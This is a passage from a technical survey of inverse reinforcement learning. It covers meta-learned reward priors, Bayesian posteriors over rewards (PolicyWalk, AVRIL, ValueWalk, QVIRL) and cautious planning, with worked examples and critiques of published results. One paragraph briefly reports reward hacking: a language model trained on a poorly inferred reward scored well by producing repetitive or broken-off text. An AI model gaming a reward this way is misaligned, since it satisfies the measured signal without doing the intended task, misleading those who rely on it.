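minimise over θ: Σ L_test(θ − α ∇L_train(θ)).

The outer loss penalises starting points that lead to memorisation. Suppose the cup is in the top-right corner in the first group of demonstrations and by the left wall in the second. If the inner step only raises the rewards of the squares on the route to the corner, the second group has a low probability. The learner therefore moves θ towards values from which the same step raises the reward of cups.

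To find the right change to θ, the learner has to differentiate through the inner step, because moving the starting point also changes the gradient at that point. By the chain rule, this multiplies the outer gradient by

I − α ∇²L_train(θ),

where I is the identity matrix and ∇² denotes the matrix of second derivatives. With a single carpet weight in the cup room, the second derivative is the curvature from the previous section, 0.17 at a weight of −2. If α = 1, the factor is 0.83, so moving the starting weight by 0.1 moves the adapted weight by 0.083.

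In a network, the second derivative includes the effect of every reward on the predicted visits. The learner must solve the planning problem again for each inner and outer loss and then differentiate through the result. This makes training computationally intensive and limits the method to environments with known dynamics and few enough states to list, although the network can take images as input.

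For a new task, the learner takes inner steps from θ on whatever demonstrations it has, with no outer loss. Xu and colleagues found that results kept improving for up to 20 steps, even when training had used only one.

### Why a few gradient steps act like a prior

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) showed that stopping gradient descent early has the same effect as a prior centred on the starting point. The two are exactly equivalent for linear regression with squared error.

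The case of one parameter shows why. Let h be the curvature of the loss. Each gradient step removes a fraction αh of the distance to the value that fits the data best, so after k steps a fraction (1 − αh)ᵏ of the distance remains. A Gaussian prior of variance q centred on the same starting point also leaves the MAP estimate short of the best fit, by a fraction 1/(1 + hq). The two estimates coincide when

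q = ((1 − αh)⁻ᵏ − 1) / h.

Fewer steps therefore correspond to a narrower prior. If αh = 0.1, one step covers 10% of the distance and 20 steps cover 88%, so the prior variance corresponding to 20 steps is about 65 times as large. By this calculation, the prior that worked best for Xu and colleagues on new tasks may have been much weaker than the one they optimised in training.

In the linear case, training learns only the centre of the prior. Its width depends on the step size, the number of steps and the new data, and need not reflect how much the rewards of the old tasks varied. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call the correspondence a coarse approximation and say the adapted parameters are unlikely to be the mode of a posterior. The method also returns a single reward with no measure of confidence.

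### What MandRIL gained in tests

The first test, SpriteWorld, used maps built from StarCraft graphics. Each task had three objects drawn from a pool of 100, one as the goal and two as obstacles. The expert also preferred dirt to grass. The reward network received only the raw pixels of an 80-by-80 image. After adapting to demonstrations in one world, it had to supply rewards for a second world with the same objects rearranged, so memorising a path would not help.

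MandRIL lost much less reward than the alternatives when it had fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects it had never seen in training. A network trained from scratch caught up at about 20 demonstrations. Two other meta-learners, which took the demonstrations as an extra input instead of following a gradient, did well in the original world but badly in the rearranged one. For the 1,000 training tasks, Xu and colleagues stored the optimal policy and visit frequencies computed from the true reward, so the prior seems to rest on much fuller knowledge of those tasks than a few demonstrations of each would provide.

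The second test used simulated houses from the SUNCG dataset. The robot had to go to an object or a place, or pick up an object and carry it elsewhere. Its input was a first-person view with an object label on every pixel. Xu and colleagues trained on 1,004 tasks and gave the learner five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often a policy optimal for the inferred reward completed the task.

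| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| MandRIL before adaptation | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| IRL after ordinary pre-training | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| IRL from scratch | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| MandRIL | 77.3% | 82.6% |

The starting point alone is a poor reward, so most of the performance comes from adapting it to the five demonstrations. Learning from scratch works surprisingly well. Xu and colleagues explain that the learner sees every view in the house while fitting the reward, about 2,258 images on average, which are varied enough to teach it useful visual features.

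MandRIL's overall success rates are inconsistent with its results by task type. In familiar houses it completed 52.3% of the pick-and-carry tasks and 90.7% of the navigation tasks, against 42.4% and 87.9% for training from scratch. The overall rates of all the other methods are consistent with a nearly even mix of the two types, which would give MandRIL about 72%, not 77.3%. In new houses, the same mix would give it about 80%, not 82.6%. If the figures by type are correct, MandRIL's lead over training from scratch is about six points in familiar houses and three in new ones. Most of that lead comes from the harder pick-and-carry tasks.

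Ordinary pre-training, which follows the average gradient over all the training tasks, gave worse results than starting from random parameters. Xu and colleagues saw the same in SpriteWorld. A plausible reason is that the goal object in one task can be an obstacle in another, so the average reward is a poor guide to either task and fine-tuning has to undo it first. Data from other tasks is evidently not enough by itself. MandRIL benefited from the same data because it was trained for adaptability.

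### Summarising a task in a few numbers

The methods in the rest of this section avoid MandRIL's need for known dynamics by building on adversarial IRL, which trains a reward network and a policy together. A classifier called a discriminator tries to tell the expert's moves from the policy's, and has the form

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)),

where f is the learned reward and π the policy. The policy tries to maximise log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, the reward plus a bonus for randomness. The learner can estimate everything it needs by trying actions in a simulator.

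Gleave and Habryka tried to meta-learn the reward network in this setting, with discouraging results. In one test, a car in a valley had to reach a flag of a certain colour, which could be on either hill. Adversarial IRL could not reliably learn this even from 100 demonstrations of a single task, so the meta-learner had no working single-task method to build on. They attribute the failure to the correct behaviour taking two different forms.

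Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed a different method, PEMIRL, in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. One network maps a demonstration to a short list of numbers, m, that summarises the task, and a second network computes the reward f(s, a, m). For a new task the learner only has to infer m, which may be three numbers or even one, while the reward network's parameters stay fixed. The training demonstrations don't need task labels.

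The basic objective doesn't force the reward to depend on m, so a network could learn a reward that doesn't use it. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term for the mutual information between m and the behaviour that the reward produces. In practice, the first network must be able to recover m from the behaviour of the policy trained with it. Without this term, the average return in one maze test fell from −14 to −39.

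Given one demonstration of a new goal position in a maze, PEMIRL's policy scored −7.4, compared with −6.7 and −7.7 for two imitation methods and −5.2 for the expert. When Yu and colleagues then moved the barrier to the other side of the maze, the imitation policies kept heading for the old gap and scored −28.6 at best. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward scored −9.0, but it had the advantage of training in the new maze. This training took about 5.4 million simulation steps, compared with 4 million for a policy trained on the true reward, and meta-training had already taken about 32 million. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the same formulation to large populations, where each agent's reward can depend on the population's overall behavior.

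In the same year as PEMIRL, Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel's *SMILe* also conditioned an adversarial learner on demonstrations, but its aim was to imitate the expert. They argue that maximum-entropy IRL works because it makes the learner visit the same states and take the same actions as the expert, and that recovering the expert's reward is not its defining feature. Their discriminator learns to summarise the demonstrations, and the policy uses that summary.

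In one test of SMILe, a simulated runner had to match the speed in a demonstration, with target speeds between 0.05 and 2.95. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while a meta-learned form of behavioural cloning missed it by 0.93. On tasks that differed in their dynamics, SMILe closed about 70% of the gap between a policy trained on the unmodified body and experts trained separately for each variant. It did less well when it had to combine several demonstrations to work out a classification rule, and was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

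### When the learner cannot practise the other tasks

PEMIRL and SMILe have to run their policies in the environments of the training tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, consider this unrealistic for many robots. For example, recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms may exist, but rebuilding those rooms would be hard. In the setting they propose, the learner has many demonstrations of other tasks and a few of the target task, but can practise only the target task. The target task varies from run to run, for example in the positions of the objects and the table.

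The MPG method builds its reward from two parts. One is a discriminator d that takes a whole demonstration and a single state and action, and estimates the probability that an expert at the demonstrated task would produce that state and action. Matching training examples combine one demonstration with a state and action from another demonstration of the same task. Mismatched examples combine a demonstration with a state and action from a different task or from the robot's current policy. The discriminator can thus learn from other tasks how to judge whether a state and action fit a demonstration, and then apply this to the new task.

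A discriminator gives little guidance once the robot has strayed far from anything an expert would do, because every move there looks equally wrong. The other part of the reward, the proximity function p, fills this gap by estimating how many steps a state is from the nearest expert state. It is zero on expert states. Elsewhere, training makes p as large as possible on the states the robot visits, subject to the constraint that for every observed move from s to s′,

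p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ,

where ζ is the cost of one step. If the robot once got from some state to an expert state in three moves, p can be at most 3ζ there. A shorter route found later lowers the limit. Pushing p up against these limits therefore makes it approximate the length of the shortest route that the robot's experience contains. The robot's own states also count as expert states if the discriminator gives them a high enough score, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the environment.

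The full reward for a move is

R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ [p(s) − p(s′)].

Liu and Zhang set λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, so a move that brings the robot one step closer to expert behaviour earns about 0.1, and the discriminator's score adds at most 1. The proximity term is a form of potential-based shaping with potential −λp and no discounting, so over a run it sums to λ times the drop in p from start to end. If p were fixed and every run ended in an expert state, the term would speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In practice, p keeps changing during training and a run can end anywhere, so the term also rewards the robot for finishing near expert states.

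MPG was tested on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven manipulation tasks, such as opening a door or pulling a lever. The learner had between 2 and 25 demonstrations of each target task and 200 of each of the other tasks. There were three of these other tasks for the maze and block stacking, and ten for manipulation. The table gives the average success rate over the nine target tasks.

| Method | Average success |
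|---|---|
| MPG | 81.2% |
| Behavioural cloning conditioned on a demonstration | 40.7% |
| GAIL, an adversarial imitation method | 35.9% |
| Adversarial IRL trained on all tasks | 26.1% |
| Reward for progress towards the goal | 19.0% |
| Discriminator trained beforehand on demonstrations only | 14.6% |
| SQIL, which rewards only the expert's own transitions | 14.4% |
| PEMIRL | 11.0% |

MPG came first on eight of the nine tasks. On average, it beat the best of the nine baselines for each task by 24.7 percentage points. It came behind only in the maze, where the reward for progress towards the goal reached 96.0% and MPG reached 94.1%. On some tasks the results varied a lot between the five random seeds. For example, MPG's 57.6% on locking a door has a 95% confidence interval of about 32 points either way, and the best baseline reached 52.0%.

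PEMIRL scored low even though it had access to the other tasks' environments, which MPG did not. Liu and Zhang attribute this to how much of its fixed training budget went to meta-training. They also started the other methods from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which PEMIRL's design did not allow. The comparison shows that meta-training is an inefficient way to learn one target task, but it does not test PEMIRL's intended use, where the same meta-training serves many new tasks. The baselines did not include MandRIL.

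MPG did worse when Liu and Zhang removed either part of the reward. It also did worse without the other tasks' demonstrations, and in most environments it then performed about as well as with the proximity function alone. Most of the discriminator's benefit therefore seems to come from the other tasks. But the learner did not need many of them. In block stacking, success rose as the number of other tasks went from two to four and levelled off between four and eight, and in lever pulling extra tasks made almost no difference. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, MPG no longer had a clear advantage over ordinary methods, as one would expect of something that works like a prior.

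MPG's learner trains the reward alongside the policy, and Liu and Zhang say that this reward cannot be reused to train a new policy from scratch. This limitation matters particularly for IRL. Gleave and Habryka had reported a similar problem with adversarial IRL, where training on the finished reward failed from most random starting points. MPG uses other tasks to learn a good training signal for one robot on one task, but not a portable account of what the expert wants.

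### How similar the new task has to be

In all these methods, a learned prior helps only if the new task resembles the old ones. Xu and colleagues assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. The experiments mostly meet this condition, and some test tasks are very close to the training tasks. SMILe's training speeds were multiples of 0.1, and its test speeds fell halfway between them. PEMIRL's walking robot had only two tasks, forwards and backwards, so a single demonstration only had to show the direction.

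Xu and colleagues' unseen objects are a stronger test, but only the objects' appearance changed. There was still one goal and two obstacles, and dirt was still better than grass. Liu and Zhang's block-stacking robot had to put a purple block on a blue one after seeing demonstrations of purple on green and black on blue, so each half of the new task had already appeared in an old one. Their manipulation tasks had less in common. The robot learned to open a drawer or lock a door from a pool of tasks that included closing drawers and doors but also playing basketball and hammering. MPG succeeded 94.1% of the time on drawers and 97.0% on doors, which suggests that fairly loose resemblance can be enough, at least when the robot can also practise the new task. Liu and Zhang still require the other demonstrations to come from the same kind of environment and the same robot.

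None of these experiments gradually makes the new task less like the old ones to find where the prior starts to do harm. A calculation in the cup room suggests what to expect. Suppose all earlier owners strongly disliked wheels on the carpet, so that the prior is centred on −5 with a standard deviation of 1, but the new owner doesn't mind and crosses the carpet in two runs out of three. After three runs, two of them across the carpet, the MAP estimate is −3.2, and the learner expects a crossing only 7% of the time. Maximum likelihood with no prior gets the weight exactly right from the same three runs, because they happen to match the owner's true proportion exactly. After 30 runs in the same proportion, the MAP estimate has risen to −0.6. The wrong prior does the most damage when there are only a few demonstrations, which is when the learner relies on it.

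The methods differ in how easily they can overcome such a prior. MandRIL can take more gradient steps, and Choi and Kim's model always keeps some probability for a reward unlike any it has seen. PEMIRL is less flexible, because if no value of m gives the right reward, more demonstrations of the new task cannot help unless the learner also retrains the reward network.

More demonstrations correct a mistaken carpet weight because the weight affects the expert's route, but they cannot correct a mistake that makes no difference to the route in that room. If the people in every earlier house wanted the cup, the learner will predict that the new owner wants it too. Such predictions are usually sensible, and they are the main benefit of having a prior. But if this owner was sending the robot to the corner to charge, more demonstrations in that room would not change the prediction.

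## Keeping a probability distribution over rewards

After five runs that avoid the carpet, the MAP estimate from the previous section gives a carpet weight of −2.6. This estimate doesn't show how uncertain the weight still is. The prior had a standard deviation of 1, and the posterior, the distribution over weights given the runs, still has a standard deviation of 0.8. Weights from about −4.3 to −1.1 remain plausible. An owner with a weight of −4.3 would cross the carpet in 3% of runs, and one with a weight of −1.1 would cross it in 40%.

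Bayesian IRL keeps the whole distribution. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a reward R after demonstrations D:

p(R | D) ∝ p(D | R) p(R).

The prior p(R) can come from other tasks or from general assumptions, and the likelihood p(D | R) comes from a model of the expert, usually the Boltzmann model. That likelihood is a product over single steps, so the learner doesn't need complete demonstrations. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the ability to use partial demonstrations, or even scattered state-action pairs, among the method's advantages.

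### An update at a fork

Suppose an expert can go left or right at a fork, and the learner assigns a prior probability of 1/3 to each of three hypotheses: the expert prefers left, prefers right, or is indifferent. The Q-values for left and right are 1 and 0 under the first hypothesis, 0 and 1 under the second, and equal under the third. With β = 2, the Boltzmann model gives the expert a probability of going left of 88% under the first hypothesis, 12% under the second, and 50% under the third.

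To update on one observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the expert's action under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to one.

| Observed so far | Prefers left | Prefers right | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Left, left | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
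| Left, left, left | 0.84 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Left, left, left, right | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The learner could also process all four observations at once. The probability of three lefts and a right is 0.88³ × 0.12 = 0.081 under the first hypothesis, 0.0015 under the second and 0.0625 under the third. Dividing each by their total gives 0.56, 0.01 and 0.43 again. The two calculations agree, and the order of the observations makes no difference, because the same numbers are multiplied each time. A learner that keeps the exact posterior can therefore throw away the old demonstrations. This relies on Ramachandran and Amir's assumption that the expert's policy is fixed.

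A learner that keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis would choose "prefers left" after three lefts. It would keep that estimate after the first right turn, even though the hypothesis's probability falls from 84% to 56%. After a second right turn it would switch to "indifferent", which then has a probability of 74%. Its predictions are also too confident. It gives another left an 88% chance both before and after the first right turn, while averaging over the posterior gives 82% before and 71% after.

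In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to language models, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next. Their expert was a model trained to avoid toxic text. The data were pairs of completions of the same prompt, one from the expert and one from a baseline model without that training. They split the pairs into five rounds, inferred a reward that was linear in features of the text, and then trained the baseline model on the posterior's mean reward. When trained on the first round's mean, the model learned to score well by producing repetitive or broken-off text. When trained on the means from later rounds, it reduced toxicity about as much as it did when trained on the true reward.

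Bou and colleagues also report that the posterior shrank in every round. They take this as direct evidence that the ambiguity was falling, and say that a widening would indicate conflicting data. This seems too generous, because they approximate each posterior by a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. With their model of the expert's choices, the variances of the best such Gaussian can only shrink, even if half the pairs contradict the other half. In the fork example, by contrast, the surprising right turn did widen the distribution. The approximation also means that updating in rounds no longer exactly matches updating in one batch. The training runs are better evidence that the later posteriors were more accurate.

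### Why the posterior is expensive to compute

The fork example is easy because it has only three hypotheses and the Q-values for each are given. A realistic reward function has a separate number for every state, or a weight for every feature, so the learner can't list all the candidates. It also has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers, because the likelihood depends on the Q-values that reward implies.

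The first answer was PolicyWalk, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. It is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed to visit each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk begins at a random reward, for which the algorithm computes the optimal policy, and then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a neighbouring reward at random.
2. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new reward. If another action now has a higher Q-value somewhere, repair the policy with a few steps of planning.
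3. Move to the new reward if its posterior probability is higher. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old one.

The last step uses only a ratio, so the learner never needs the total it divided by in the fork example. The repair in the second step is usually small, because a slight change in the reward seldom changes the policy much. But a long walk still requires a lot of planning.

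Ramachandran and Amir proved that the walk converges in a number of steps that grows roughly as the square of the number of states N. The proof requires a uniform prior and rewards no larger than order 1/N. They say the limit on rewards does not restrict the result, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But with β fixed, rewards that small make the expert's choices nearly random in a large environment, so the proof covers only demonstrations that contain little information about the reward.

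*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) explains why earlier Bayesian methods did not scale to larger problems. Those methods assumed a reward linear in hand-made features and a finite number of states, and, most importantly, they solved a planning problem at every step. In an environment that needs deep reinforcement learning, solving the planning problem once can take hours, and the sampler would have to solve it thousands of times.

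### AVRIL: fitting a distribution in a single training run

Chan and van der Schaar replaced sampling with variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. Their method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. The first outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, which define a distribution q. The second outputs a single Q-value for each action. Training maximises the sum over the recorded steps of

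log P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ p) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)).

The first term is larger when the Q-values make the expert's actions more probable, and on its own it would be behavioural cloning. The second keeps q close to the prior p. The third is large when q assigns high probability to Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), the reward that the Q-values imply for the step. This term keeps the two networks consistent, and the weight λ sets how closely they must agree.

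AVRIL needs neither planning nor a simulator, so it suits medicine, where nobody can try out policies on patients. Chan and van der Schaar trained it on daily records from intensive care to predict whether doctors would ventilate a patient and whether they would give antibiotics. It had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods they compared. The reward it inferred for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below the average for intensive-care patients, which makes medical sense.

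They call training a single Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards "theoretically suspect", since every reward has its own Q-values. In the fork example, once the learner settles on Q-values of 1 and 0, those values imply that the expert prefers left, and any uncertainty q still expresses must be consistent with that preference.

### ValueWalk: working backwards from Q-values

Going from a reward to its Q-values means planning, but going the other way takes one subtraction per action. Rearranging the definition of the Q-value gives the inverse Bellman equation:

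R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the three-square corridor from earlier, moving from the door to the middle had a Q-value of 9, and the best action in the middle had a Q-value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the reward for that move must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, as it was under the "cup" reward.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler built on this calculation. ValueWalk moves through sets of Q-values. For each set, it computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards they imply. Because the calculation is differentiable, ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible points. The table gives the seconds of computing per effective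 sample, the equivalent of one independent sample. The middle row is PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo added.

| Method | Gridworld with 9 states | With 36 states | With 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original. Using gradients accounts for a factor of 13, and working with Q-values accounts for the remaining factor of 24.

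On the smallest grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors from 50 demonstrated steps. The expert headed for a corner where the run ended. The reward there could have been positive, or it could have been mildly negative if the expert went there to escape unpleasant squares. A single estimate would have hidden this ambiguity, but the posterior included both possibilities, and its samples with a negative reward in the corner also had negative rewards elsewhere.

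AVRIL's posterior on the same grid was much narrower, and it gave the true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle extremely low probability. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to AVRIL's use of a single set of Q-values, which tightly constrains the rewards. AVRIL also estimated about the same reward for the obstacle as for most other squares. The expert never visited the obstacle, and AVRIL in its original form learns nothing about states outside the demonstrations. A learner that knows the dynamics can infer from the expert's detour that the obstacle probably has a low reward.

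In three standard control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander), ValueWalk came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL needed. Training ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) combined the two approaches. Its method, QVIRL, uses variational inference, as AVRIL does, but keeps a distribution over the Q-values and derives the rewards from it.

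In QVIRL, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value for each state and action, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. The closer two actions' embeddings are, the more strongly QVIRL correlates their Q-values. Together, these outputs define one joint Gaussian over the Q-values. The correlations matter because demonstrations can reveal the difference between two Q-values but little about their level, since adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged.

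Two steps in the calculation have no exact formula. The first is the maximum in the inverse Bellman equation, since the larger of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses Charles Clark's 1961 method, which takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If two Q-values are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler option is to use the distribution of whichever action has the higher mean. In this example, that would put the next state's value at 0, which is 0.56 too low, making the inferred reward 0.51 too high with γ = 0.9. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler option usually works well too, because in most states one action is clearly the best.

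The other step is the probability of the expert's action when the Q-values are uncertain. With two actions whose mean Q-values differ by d, QVIRL uses the approximation

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−βd / √(1 + 3β²v/π²))),

where v is the variance of the difference and π is the ordinary constant 3.14. Uncertainty pulls the prediction towards a coin toss. At the fork, with d = 1 and β = 2, the expert goes left with probability 88% if the learner is certain of the Q-values, and 79% if the difference has a standard deviation of 1.

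In training, QVIRL minimises the negative log-probability of the expert's actions plus the KL divergence from the prior to the implied distribution over rewards. In a small environment with known dynamics, it computes the divergence over every state and action. In larger environments, it uses steps sampled from the demonstrations and preferably also from other behaviour, such as the learner's own attempts. Without that other behaviour, the distribution would not be trained in states the expert never visited.

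### How well QVIRL matches the true posterior

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps. They used ValueWalk, which is practical at this size, as the reference for the true posterior. They gave AVRIL knowledge of the dynamics and tuned its λ on ten other worlds. In the table, a return of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best possible one.

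| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contain the true reward | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| 90% intervals that contain the expert's true action probability | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Average log-density of the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Return of a policy planned on the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

QVIRL's reward intervals are about as wide as they should be. AVRIL's intervals exclude the true reward almost half the time, and its policy did worse than acting at random.

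The coverage figures are weak evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues drew the rewards from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and gave the methods the same Gaussian as their prior, along with the correct β. A learner that simply returned the prior would therefore also cover the true reward 90% of the time. Its average log-density would be about −2.52, only slightly below the reference's −2.43, so twenty-five steps evidently reveal little about most of the 64 squares. The test does show that QVIRL is not overconfident when its assumptions hold, but the returns are better evidence that it learned something useful. The comparison does not include a policy planned on the prior alone, which would have shown how much of the 70.8 came from the demonstrations.

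QVIRL also works in larger environments. In Lunar Lander and a motorway-driving simulator, it came close to the expert's returns with fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, and its results varied less between runs. The advantage disappeared as data accumulated, and all the methods reached expert level by 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the driving task. Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

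Bajgar and colleagues then trained QVIRL on raw pixels from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. In Pong it scored 19.7, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function, and 19.1 for behavioural cloning. In Space Invaders, QVIRL scored 701, IQ-Learn 740 and behavioural cloning 597. AVRIL scored −5.2 in Pong and 658 in Space Invaders. QVIRL therefore kept a distribution over rewards with little loss of performance, but in these two games it didn't improve on a good single estimate.

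The distribution was more useful when the learner could choose where the expert started the next demonstration, using query rules described in a later section. In the gridworlds, QVIRL learned almost as fast as ValueWalk over 30 queries, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. ValueWalk is too slow to serve as a reference in Lunar Lander. There, both query rules that Bajgar and colleagues tried with QVIRL did much better than choosing starting points at random.

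### Acting on a posterior

A robot that has a distribution over rewards still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the highest expected return is the optimal policy for the mean reward. This holds because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend only on how often the policy visits each state. Averaging the return over the posterior therefore gives the same number as computing it with the mean reward, so the robot has to solve only one planning problem.

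*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that the best policy for the mean reward can be inconsistent with what the expert did, because the average includes many rewards that don't fit the demonstrations. The alternative is to plan on the most probable (MAP) reward. Ramachandran and Amir had argued against this because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest one may not be representative. If the goal is to maximize expected return, their theorem seems to settle the question in favor of the mean reward. The best policy need not copy every move if the expert sometimes makes mistakes.

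The mean reward is a poor basis for planning when a bad outcome would do much more harm than a good one would do good. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a robot knows the reward of every tile except one. After one demonstration, a shortcut over the unknown tile has a Q-value of 8.0 under the mean reward, and the route around it has 5.2, so the robot takes the shortcut. If the robot instead plans on the mean minus two standard deviations, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the robot goes around.

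A more common criterion is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst few per cent of the rewards in the posterior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises a mixture of the two,

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ, unrelated to AVRIL's weight, runs from 0 for full caution to 1 for none. They take a sample of rewards from the posterior and solve the problem as a linear programme, which is fast even with thousands of states.

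Suppose a learner has ten sampled rewards. A shortcut earns 9 under nine of them and −20 under the tenth, while a detour earns 5 under all ten. The shortcut has the higher average, 6.1, but its average over the worst 10% is −20. If the learner puts weight λ on the overall average and 1 − λ on the worst-10% average, it prefers the detour unless λ is above about 0.96.

Caution also depends on what the learner compares its policy with. Brown and colleagues gave a learner a single demonstration in a grid of white and red squares, in which the expert walked only on white. A policy that maximised CVaR still cut through one red square, because white squares also carried a penalty under some of the sampled rewards, which made a long detour risky. When they measured return relative to the demonstration's return, the most cautious policy avoided red completely, because its worst cases were now the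 rewards under which the expert had been right to avoid red.

Pure worst-case planning can be useless in practice. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. QVIRL's gridworld tests show how much a milder form of caution reduces average return. In this table, the last two columns show the policy's average return under the reference posterior, first over all rewards and then over the worst 10%.

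| Policy | Return under the true reward | Expected return | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean reward | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean reward | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk, caution lowered expected return by 4.4 points and raised return in the worst cases by 2.2 points. With QVIRL, it lowered expected return by 16.8 points and raised the worst cases by 0.7, a gain well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tails of the posterior less accurately than its centre. A learner with inaccurate tails guards against the wrong rewards, so caution lowers its expected return without improving its worst cases much. They also state that caution lowered the mean return for every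 method, but AVRIL's return rose on both measures, because its mean reward was such a poor guide that almost any hedge would have helped.

The ValueWalk and QVIRL policies earned much less under the true reward than the posterior predicted. ValueWalk's mean-reward policy, for example, earned 75.4 against a predicted 112.1. One possible reason is that Bajgar and colleagues made the most rewarding tenth of the squares terminal, so a run ends there and the robot collects the reward only once. The prior treats a square's reward as unrelated to whether it is terminal, so the posterior can still assign high rewards to non-terminal squares, where the robot could collect them indefinitely.

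### Is the prior arbitrary?

When there are only a handful of demonstrations, the choice of prior can decide which reward the learner considers most likely. Suppose the learner at the fork had started with a probability of 80% that the expert is indifferent and 10% for each preference. After seeing the expert go left three times, it would still favour indifference, by 59% to 41%. After ten times, it would be 97% sure that the expert prefers left.

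Bayesian methods require a choice of prior, but other methods make the same kind of choice implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's original algorithm is equivalent to MAP estimation with a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that most non-Bayesian algorithms amount to MAP estimation with various priors and ways of scoring how well rewards fit the demonstrations. Stating the prior lets researchers criticise and improve it. In simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir compared priors that treat every state separately with one that links the rewards of similar states. For example, whether a door is locked hardly matters once the player has the treasure, so states that differ only in this way should have similar rewards. The linked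 prior recovered the rewards significantly more accurately.

This reply is fair, but it doesn't help with rewards that produce identical behaviour. In the corridor, the "cup" and "middle" rewards give every demonstration the same probability, so their relative probability stays as the prior set it. If the prior gives each move's reward an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, the "cup" reward has 1.5 times the probability density of the "middle" reward. With a standard deviation of 3, it has 90 times the density. A posterior can therefore strongly favour one reward over another even when the demonstrations don't distinguish them, and a reader can detect this only by comparing the posterior with the prior.

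### When the approximation is overconfident

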